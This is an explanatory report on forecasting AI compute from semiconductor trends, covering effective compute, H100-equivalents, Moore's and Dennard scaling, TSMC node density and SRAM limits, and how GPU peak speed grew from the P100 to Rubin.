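# Forecasting effective AI compute from semiconductor trends and chiplet integration

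## What a forecast of AI compute has to predict

Compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out to train and run artificial intelligence models or, in a looser use, the hardware that can carry it out. Almost all of it takes place on specialized processors, called AI chips or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models, and much of the data on this subject comes from it.)

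A forecast of AI compute estimates how much of this arithmetic will be available in a later year. One way to make one is to start from trends in how many transistors fit on a piece of silicon, how many operations a chip performs per second, how fast data moves in and out of memory, and how manufacturers join several pieces of silicon into one unit. These trends have long records. But getting from a transistor count to an amount of useful work takes several steps, and a forecast can go wrong at each one.

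### From the transistor to the package

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern AI chip contains billions of them. Manufacturers print the circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, then cut it into rectangular pieces called dies. The lithography machine that projects the pattern can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 mm at a time, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. This reticle limit holds an ordinary die to about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia gets past the limit in the B200 by linking two dies.

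A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as N3 or N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. The number in a node's name used to refer to a length on the transistor, but today it is a label that doesn't specify the transistor's size or density.

Logic circuits do the arithmetic and memory circuits hold the data. Some memory (SRAM, used for caches) sits on the same die as the logic, but most of an AI chip's memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of separately made memory dies beside the logic die. The package is the finished unit that contains all these dies, and it is what a buyer means by "a chip". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's H100 package holds one logic die and five HBM stacks, while the later H200 holds the same logic die and six stacks of a more advanced type.

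"Chip" can mean either a die or a package, and confusing the two can distort a forecast. A B200 package contains two dies, so multiplying the number of dies by the speed of a package gives twice the true total.

### Operations and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the number of operations per second in FLOP/s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists research projects under both measures because some need few operations in total but a lot of hardware at once. For instance, researchers testing a new way of splitting work across GPUs need many GPUs but may not have to train a whole model.

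A speed in FLOP/s also needs a number format, which sets how many bits each number uses. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and about 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. Common formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so comparing an old chip's 32-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed mixes the change of format with any improvement in the silicon.

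Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large body of data. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. The same GPUs can do both. Stratechery gives the example of Colossus 1, a data center whose GPUs were first used for training and which Anthropic has since contracted to use. The number of chips therefore doesn't determine how much training will happen.

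### Delivered compute and effective compute

In a 2023 article on hardware and AI progress, the magazine Asterisk writes the compute of a training run as a product of training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilization. The same product works for any group of chips over any period:

$$\text{delivered compute} = \text{packages in use} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per package} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

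Peak FLOP/s is a chip's speed on its specification sheet, and utilization is the share of that speed used for useful work. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. Asterisk put utilization in practice at 30 to 75% at best.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, in a 16-bit format and at an assumed utilization of 40%. Then

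$$10^5 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is about the right size for a frontier model. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster in the example would need 146 days to do that much computation.

Delivered compute says nothing about how well developers use the operations. Better training methods and better data let them reach the same model performance with fewer. Effective compute adds a factor for this:

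$$\text{effective compute} = \text{delivered compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency is the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in a chosen base year, divided by the computation needed to reach it today. If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year and an equally good one needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ today, algorithmic efficiency is 4, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today counts as 4 × 10²⁶ base-year FLOP.

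*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate of growth in effective compute. It multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in compute used in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a roughly 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. The efficiency gain is the reduction in the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The estimate therefore applies a gain measured at a fixed and by then modest level of accuracy to the largest experiments of the day. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that measuring at such a low accuracy tends to understate progress.

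Effective compute is hard to measure because its definition depends on a chosen level of model performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it a relative metric for this reason and says it is harder to measure than training compute. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain reflect this difficulty, ranging from about 1.1× to 300× in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

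Writers also use "effective compute" in more than one way. Some mean only what the hardware delivers after idle time, which is the same as delivered compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* keeps the algorithmic factor but also offers a second way to split the total, into hardware resources and efficiency. This second split counts hardware improvements as part of efficiency. A growth rate for "effective compute" is hard to interpret without knowing which factors it includes.

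### How growth rates combine

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year. Together these give 2.56× a year, which agrees with the paper's finding that the performance of these systems doubled every nine months (about 2.5× a year).

Shares of growth are calculated with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020. The two estimates may not cover the same models, so the combination below is only an illustration.

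| Factor | Share | log₁₀ of yearly growth | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 40% | 0.280 | 1.90× |
| Longer runs | 33% | 0.231 | 1.70× |
| Better chips | 27% | 0.189 | 1.54× |
| Product | 100% | 0.699 | 5.0× |

Adding the percentages directly (90% + 70% + 54%) would give growth of only about 3.1×.

The split also lets a forecaster estimate how growth would change if one factor stalled, which they could not do by only extending the overall 5× trend. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5× to about 2.9× a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* warns that compute growth could slow this way after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

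### The H100-equivalent

Analysts usually add up chips of very different speeds in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Dense figures exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which inflates some specification sheets. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* imply ratios of about 1.3 for AMD's MI300X, 0.32 for Nvidia's older A100 and 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia made with reduced processing power for the Chinese market.

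The choice of 8-bit formats usually matters little, because most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations per second and the H100's is 989 trillion, so the ratio is again 0.32.

A total in H100e already includes both the number of packages and the peak FLOP/s per package from the identity above. Converting the total to FLOP/s means multiplying it by the peak FLOP/s of one H100 in a stated number format. Using a newer chip's peak FLOP/s instead would count the hardware improvement twice.

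The H100e unit does not account for utilization, time or memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that the H100 and H200 have the same processing performance. Each therefore counts as one H100e, although the H200 is better for inference because of its memory. Omitting memory can make a large difference across the whole market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for "agentic" inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6× in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

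Epoch AI's chip counts are also uncertain, with 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. The totals cover chips that designers have delivered, including some not yet installed, and do not explicitly subtract retired chips. Retirements probably make little difference for now because sales are growing so fast.

### Four quantities under one name

In the news, "compute" can mean the speed of one chip, the world's stock of chips, the fleet available to one company, or the number of operations that went into a single model. The first three are rates, measured in FLOP/s or H100e, and the last is a total, measured in FLOP.

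Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. At 16-bit speeds and 40% utilization, 15 million H100s could perform all the operations of the Grok 4 training run in about a day. Nobody could run such a job, because the chips are in many places and belong to many owners, but the comparison shows how much the world's total capacity exceeds what a single training run uses. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, but the total stock need not grow at the same rate.

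A company's fleet can mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the chips developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind cannot use a large portion of Google's chips because Google rents them out or assigns them to other work. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that two Amazon campuses serving Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, or about 870,000 H100e at its conversion rate of 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e.

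### Why people forecast compute

Much of the interest in forecasting AI compute comes from attempts to estimate when AI will reach some level of capability. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the best-known model of this type, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, and in what year somebody could afford it. To estimate the year, she multiplied forecasts of how many operations a dollar buys, how many dollars a developer will spend on one training run, and how much algorithms will have improved, so an error in the hardware trend changes the estimated date. The more recent *Compute Forecast*, published with the scenario AI 2027, excludes chips below a set level of processing performance.

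Investors and companies also have a financial reason to forecast AI compute. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown, and chipmakers, memory makers and data center builders must commit money well before the demand arrives.

A forecast of compute also predicts how many models will be covered by laws that set thresholds in training FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the example above would pass in three days. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When a threshold is fixed in FLOP, models just under it will become more capable each year as algorithmic efficiency rises. *Training Compute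 Thresholds* reports growing interest in effective compute as a regulatory measure, but a regulator who adopted it would first have to settle on a figure for algorithmic progress.

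## Transistor density and transistor cost

Many hardware forecasts begin with Moore's law, usually understood as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Writers also use the name for at least three other trends: growth in transistors per square millimetre, per dollar and per watt. For decades all four grew at similar enough rates that it rarely mattered which one a writer meant. They now grow at quite different rates, so a forecaster who uses the growth rate of one to project another will get the wrong answer.

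### Moore's two papers

Gordon Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. He pointed out that adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of its silicon and package over more of them, but also makes a fatal defect more likely. At any given time, some number of components therefore has the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore estimated that it had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He drew his line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

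The two-year doubling comes from Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), which also breaks down the growth since 1959 by cause. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, much of which meant leaving less of the chip empty. Over 16 years, these factors equal annual growth of 1.21×, 1.24× and 1.33×, which together produce the yearly doubling he had observed.

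Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. Without it, larger chips and finer lines would give about 1.5× a year, and he forecast a doubling roughly every two years (1.41× a year) by the end of the 1970s. This slower rate still includes growth in chip size. Finer lines alone had raised density by 1.24× a year, doubling it about every three years. The largest AI dies are now close to the reticle limit, so transistors per chip can keep growing faster than density only if manufacturers join several dies.

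Most popular statements of Moore's law no longer mention cost, although Intel's *Press Kit* still specifies a doubling "with minimal rise in cost".

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how engineers could shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by a factor *k*. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by *k* and voltage squared by *k*², so energy per switch falls by *k*³. The transistor also switches *k* times faster, and *k*² times as many fit in the same area:

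$$\frac{\text{power}}{\text{area}} \propto \underbrace{k^2}_{\text{transistors per area}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{k^3}}_{\text{energy per switch}} \times \underbrace{k}_{\text{switches per second}} = 1$$

With a scaling factor of *k* = 1.4, a chip holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and gives off no more heat. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually have melted.

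The industry followed these rules only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations and began to fall in step with feature size only in the mid-1990s. Clock speed meanwhile doubled with each generation, faster than the transistors improved, because designers also cut the amount of work in each clock cycle. Power per unit area rose about 30-fold.

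The scaling stopped because engineers could not keep lowering the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on. Some current leaks through even below this voltage, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold. This sensitivity depends on temperature and not on the size of the transistor. Engineers also had to keep the supply voltage well above the threshold, or the transistor would be slow. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130 nm node onward.

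At a fixed voltage, energy per switch falls by a factor of only *k* instead of *k*³. Doubling the density then raises power per area by 1.4× at the same clock speed, and by 2× if the clock speeds up as Dennard's rules would have allowed. Designers therefore held down clock speeds, which Asterisk describes as flat since 2004. Since then, most of the benefit of extra transistors has come from doing more operations in parallel. If work can be split between two units, running both at half speed uses less power than running one at full speed.

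### Node names and stated gains

Node names overstate gains in transistor density. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), an analysis of papers from a leading semiconductor conference, reports a density gain of 1.6 to 1.7× from N5 to N3. If the names stood for lengths of 5 and 3 nm, the gain would have been (5/3)², or 2.8×.

N2P is an improved version of N2 with the same design rules. After N2, TSMC names its nodes in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 would be "1.4 nm". The gains below come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and, for A13, from the announcement by TSMC (2026).

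| Node | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E | 1.2× logic, 1.15× chip | +18% | −36% |
| A16 | N2P | up to 1.10× chip | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% |
| A14 | N2 | over 1.2× logic | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× (6% less area) | no figure | no figure |

Logic density covers logic circuits alone, while chip density covers a mix of logic, memory and other circuits. TSMC began volume production of N2 in 2025 and has scheduled A16 for 2026, A14 for 2028 and A13 for 2029. It also plans N2U, another version of N2, for 2028, with a density gain of only 2 to 3%.

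A designer can take the speed gain, the power gain, or some of each, but not both in full. A forecaster also can't multiply the gains for A16 and A14 together, because TSMC measures both from the N2 generation.

Transistors per watt are now increasing faster than transistors per square millimetre. N7 had 3 times the logic density of N16 with a power saving of up to 55%, so a fully packed chip at the same speed gave off about 1.35 times as much heat per unit area (3 × 0.45). For N2P, the same calculation gives 0.74 (1.15 × 0.64) because density gains have slowed so much. From N3E to N2 and then to A14, each step cuts power by up to 30%, which roughly doubles the number of transistors a watt can run in about five years, or 15% a year. These savings help operators who are short of electricity, but they don't increase the number of transistors on a die.

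### Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

N2's power savings come partly from its gate-all-around transistors. In these, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets (nanosheets), and the gate that controls the current surrounds each sheet. In the FinFETs used through N3, current flows through an upright fin and the gate covers only three sides. The fuller coverage gives the gate tighter control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off, and designers can run it at a lower voltage for the same speed. This eases the leakage problem that ended Dennard scaling but doesn't remove the temperature limit behind it.

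A16 adds backside power delivery. On an ordinary chip, the wires that carry power and the wires that carry signals share the metal layers above the transistors. TSMC's design, Super Power Rail, brings power in from the back of the wafer. This leaves the front free for signals, so circuits can sit closer together (TSMC, 2024). The supply also loses less voltage on the way to the transistors. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail*, TSMC's approach, which connects power directly to the transistor from below, saves more area than the alternatives, including Intel's PowerVia.

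This density gain comes from moving wires to the back of the chip, which a manufacturer can do only once. A14 does not have backside power, but TSMC plans to add it in A12, a variant due in 2029.

### Why SRAM needs its own density figure

Transistor density varies within a node. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* describes the short, medium and tall versions of standard logic circuits that TSMC offers for N3E, which designers mix depending on whether they want density or speed. The largest difference in density is between logic and SRAM, the memory in a chip's caches.

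SRAM normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The cell is already about as compact as designers can make it, so it gains little from the rearrangements that have helped logic. Its size has barely changed in three generations:

| Node | SRAM cell area (µm²) |
|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 0.021 |
| TSMC N3B (the original N3) | 0.0199 |
| TSMC N3E | 0.021 |
| TSMC N2 | 0.021 |
| Intel 4 | 0.024 |
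| Intel 18A | 0.021 |

The N5 and N3 figures come from WikiChip Fuse, and the Intel 4 figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. IEEE Spectrum (2025) gives 0.021 for both 18A and N2.

The list of research papers in TSMC's *Memory* gives an SRAM cell size of 0.021 µm² for N2, with a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous node. The gain came from the circuits around the cells. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that TSMC made these circuits smaller and the blocks of cells larger. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a smaller cell of about 0.0175 µm², which would have been a real return to shrinking, and some forecasts may contain that number.

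Reducing the supporting circuitry can't raise density much further. A square millimetre filled only with 0.021 µm² cells would hold 47.6 megabits, so at 38.1 megabits the cells already take up 80% of the area. Removing all of the supporting circuitry, which TSMC can't do, would raise density by only another factor of 1.25.

An 800 mm² die on N5 that is half logic and half cache would shrink unevenly if the same design moved to newer nodes. The logic would become 1.6 times denser on N3E, then another 1.2 times denser on N2. The cache would not shrink on N3E and would become 1.1 times denser on N2.

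| Node | Logic (mm²) | Cache (mm²) | Total (mm²) | Cache share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| N3E | 250 | 400 | 650 | 62% |
| N2 | 208 | 364 | 572 | 64% |

Logic density rises 1.92× over the two steps, but overall die density rises only 1.40×. Using the logic figure for this die would overestimate its transistor count by more than a third.

The 1.6 to 1.7× density gain for N3 over N5 is better read as a figure for logic than for a whole chip. WikiChip Fuse calls it "chip-level", but in the same article's example, a chip with 22.5% of its area in SRAM on N5 shrinks from 56 to 44 mm² on N3, a gain of 1.27×.

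SRAM may start shrinking again. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has presented an SRAM design for nodes beyond 2 nm that is nearly twice as dense as SRAM on N3. Designers can also move cache to a separate die made with a cheaper process.

### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

A new node lowers the cost of a transistor only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. Asterisk used data from the consultancy International Business Strategies to argue that cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has since risen to "$2.16" at 3 nm. The article gives no unit for this price. A chip holds billions of transistors, so this can't be the price of one, and only the direction of the trend is usable.

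*Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older chip processes, gives estimates in which the cost still falls, but very little at the end. The first three rows below are from the article, with 12 nm set to 1, and the last row is wafer price multiplied by area.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
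| Transistor cost | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Wafer price × area | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Before losses to defects, the last two rows should be about the same, but they clearly differ at 3 nm. The article cites two sources for its table, which may explain the mismatch. The step from 5 to 3 nm saved 4% according to the article's cost row, but about 21% when calculated from wafer price and area.

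Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating all transistors alike. From 5 to 3 nm, the wafer price in this table rises by 24%. Logic becomes 1.6 times denser, so its cost per transistor falls by about 22%. The half-cache die from the example above becomes only 1.23 times denser, so its cost per transistor stays about the same. SRAM does not get denser, so its cost per transistor rises by the full 24%.

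Manufacturing has also become harder. In *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, James attributes the higher cost of 3 nm to layers that needed more than one exposure of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. For N3E, TSMC went back to single exposures on some layers and accepted a lower density. TSMC expects costs to improve again. Its 2024 annual report lists cost among A14's advantages over 2 nm but gives no figure.

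A new node can still be valuable to a buyer when cost per transistor is flat. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) argues that the value of new processes kept rising as shrinking slowed, if value includes performance and power as well as size. In a forecast, though, gains in performance and power belong in separate factors. Based on the evidence from N5 to N3E, transistors per dollar have grown by between zero and about 8% a year.

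### Physical limits and stacking

Several physical effects make it difficult to shrink transistors further. One is tunnelling, in which electrons pass through a barrier they lack the energy to climb over. This happens exponentially more often as the barrier gets thinner. Tunnelling through the insulator under the gate was already a problem by the early 2000s. Manufacturers got around it by using materials that have the same electrical effect in a thicker layer, but tunnelling also limits how short the channel under the gate can be.

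Thermal noise also limits how small transistors can get. Asterisk explains that a transistor would switch at random if heat supplied enough energy to flip it, and cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm. The magazine expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. N3 hasn't passed this limit, since its name doesn't refer to gate length. The limit depends on the material. A team at Tsinghua University has reported a 0.34 nm transistor made with graphene and molybdenum disulfide, though a laboratory device doesn't show that billions can be made on a chip.

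Both wavelength and randomness limit lithography. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a spot on the wafer receives *N* on average, the number varies by about √*N*. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1%, but with 100 it is 10%, enough to leave edges rough or contacts missing. Halving a feature's width cuts the number of photons it receives to a quarter and doubles the relative variation. EUV makes this worse because each photon carries about 14 times the energy of one from the previous generation of machines, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. Manufacturers can increase the dose, but then each wafer takes longer and costs more.

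Density could keep rising if manufacturers build upward. A chip needs two types of transistor, and placing one on top of the other could double density without shrinking either. Asterisk estimated in 2023 that 3D designs and advanced packaging together would raise density at least tenfold by 2030. TSMC's plans fall well short of that, and its A14 and A13 nodes still use nanosheets rather than stacking the two transistor types. TSMC plans to stack one A14 die on another in 2029, which would give about 2.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a single N3E die.

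Stacking also doesn't reduce power or cost per transistor the way shrinking used to. Two layers of the same transistors produce twice the heat over the same area, and two dies require twice as much processed silicon. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* optimistically predicts a trillion transistors in one package by the end of the decade, but it also calls energy the most daunting challenge in computing. A forecaster who counts dies separately should exclude stacked dies from transistor density to avoid counting the second die twice.

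### A yearly density factor

TSMC's figures support a growth rate in chip density of about 1.07× a year for the rest of this decade. Density rises by 1.15× from N3E to N2 and, by TSMC's estimate, by about 1.2× from N2 to A14. A13 adds another 1.06×. Together, these gains come to about 1.46× in the roughly six years after N3E entered volume production in late 2023. Backside power could add a one-time gain of up to 10%, which would raise the rate to about 1.08× a year.

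How fast a particular chip's transistor density grows depends mostly on how much SRAM it has. For the half-cache die above, growth from N3E to A14 would be about 1.04× a year if SRAM gets no denser after N2. For pure logic, growth is about 1.11× a year, measured from the start of N5 production in 2020 to A14 in 2028. A reasonable range is therefore 1.04 to 1.11× a year, as long as TSMC keeps to its dates. Some forecasts, such as a model by Epoch AI, also set a minimum transistor size at which growth stops.

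At 1.07× a year, density doubles in about ten years. A doubling every two years would multiply it by 32 over the same period.

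## From transistors to operations per second

Between Nvidia's P100 (2016) and H100 (2022), the number of transistors per chip rose about fivefold, while peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 47-fold. A forecast based on transistor counts would have missed most of that gain. But much of the gain came from design changes that Nvidia can't easily repeat, so extrapolating the speed trend is risky too.

### The factors in peak FLOP/s

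Peak FLOP/s per package is a product of five factors:

$$\text{peak FLOP/s} = \text{area} \times \text{density} \times \text{active share} \times \frac{\text{operations per cycle}}{\text{active transistor}} \times \text{clock speed}$$

Area times density gives the number of transistors, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second. The active share should be the fraction of transistors that do arithmetic, but Nvidia doesn't publish this. A rough substitute is the fraction of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that work in the chip as sold. SMs are the repeated blocks that contain the arithmetic units, and Nvidia includes spares so it can sell dies with a few defects.

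According to Nvidia (2020), the A100 has 108 working SMs out of 128, and each performs 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle in 16-bit formats. A multiply-add counts as two operations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* gives a clock speed of 1.41 GHz, so the peak is

$$108 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \times 1.41 \times 10^9 \approx 3.12 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

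The H100 has 132 working SMs out of 144, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports, and Nvidia states that each does twice as much matrix arithmetic per cycle. Its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion therefore implies a clock speed of about 1.83 GHz. With the die area and transistor count that Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, lists for the H100, the whole step looks like this:

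| Factor | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 0.99 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 65.6 | 98.3 | 1.50 |
| Active share (working SMs) | 84% | 92% | 1.09 |
| 16-bit operations per cycle per million active transistors | 4.8 | 7.4 | 1.52 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.17 |

The H100 has only 1.48 times as many transistors as the A100. Scaling the A100's speed by that ratio gives about 460 trillion operations per second, less than half the H100's actual speed. On a logarithmic scale, transistors account for about a third of the gain in speed. Operations per active transistor account for slightly more than a third, and clock speed for most of the rest.

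The H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with up to 400 for the A100, so part of the gain in clock speed came from letting the chip use more power.

Nvidia claims that the H100's matrix units are up to six times as fast as the A100's. That figure compares the H100 running in 8 bits with the A100 running in 16, which doubles the 3.17-fold speedup at equal precision.

### Six chips in one number format

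The table below extends the comparison to other generations, with all speeds given for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The transistor counts for the P100 and V100 come from Tom's Hardware, the P100's speed from Epoch AI, and the figures for the B200 and Rubin from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Dies | Transistors (billions) | Peak per package (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak per die | FLOP/s per transistor |
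|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 1 | 15.3 | 21 | 21 | 1,400 |
| V100 (2017) | 1 | 21.1 | 125 | 125 | 5,900 |
| A100 (2020) | 1 | 54.2 | 312 | 312 | 5,800 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 | 989 | 989 | 12,400 |
| B200 (2024) | 2 | 208 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 10,800 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 336 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 11,900 |

Speed per transistor rose sharply twice, with the V100 and the H100. It hardly changed in the other three steps, where transistor count predicted speed to within about 15%. All progress in 16-bit speed since the H100 has come from adding transistors.

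Transistor count overpredicts the speedup from the H100 to the B200. The B200 package has 2.6 times as many transistors but is only 2.27 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Per die, the ratios are 1.30 and 1.14. Nvidia probably used some of the extra transistors for features that don't raise 16-bit speed, such as circuits for shorter number formats, the link between the two dies, and connections to more memory stacks. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that Nvidia now publishes less detail about its designs than it used to, so it is hard to tell how many transistors each feature uses.

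The result reverses if each chip runs in its fastest dense format. The B200 can do 9,000 trillion operations per second in 4 bits, while the H100 has no 4-bit hardware and peaks at 1,979 trillion in 8 bits. The B200 is therefore 4.5 times as fast with 2.6 times the transistors. Similarly, Rubin's 16-bit speed is 1.8 times the B200's, but its stated 4-bit speed for training, 35,000 trillion operations per second, is 3.9 times the B200's.

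Nvidia also put 30% more transistors on each B200 die than on the H100 die without moving to a new process node, using a variant of the H100's process. Density can vary by about that much within a node. Lynskey gives 98 million transistors per square millimetre for the H100 and 125 million for a graphics die on the same node.

In the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed has grown about 1.2× a year per die and 1.4× a year per package. Per-package speed grew faster because packages went from one die to two in a single step, so a forecaster who extends the 1.4× rate assumes that packages will keep gaining dies at the same pace.

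### Matrix units

The V100's jump in speed per transistor came from matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per cycle. For each one, the chip also has to fetch an instruction, read three numbers and store the result, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

A matrix unit does many multiply-adds per instruction. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the first version, which multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, using 64 multiply-adds in one cycle. Doing these separately would require reading 192 numbers, but the matrix unit reads only the 48 in the three matrices because it reuses them. For *n*×*n* matrices, the unit does *n*³ multiply-adds and reads 3*n*² numbers, so larger matrices need fewer reads per multiply-add. A Tensor Core on the A100 does 256 multiply-adds per cycle, and one on the H100 does 512.

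This works for AI because most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. It doesn't help with other work, for which the A100's 16-bit peak is 78 trillion operations per second instead of 312 trillion.

The energy savings also shrink as instruction overhead falls. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated that fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiply-add, but only about 22% as much as the arithmetic in one matrix instruction. Removing that remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total. No future design can repeat the saving from the first matrix units, though larger units can still reduce the energy used to move data.

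### Shorter number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. Multiplying two significands of *m* bits by the ordinary method takes *m*² one-bit products, so the size of the multiplier grows roughly with the square of the significand's length.

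| Format | Total bits | Significand bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The significand lengths include a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. Going from FP32 to FP16 halves the number of bits but shrinks this part of the circuit by a factor of almost five. Going from FP16 to FP8 shrinks it by a factor of more than seven.

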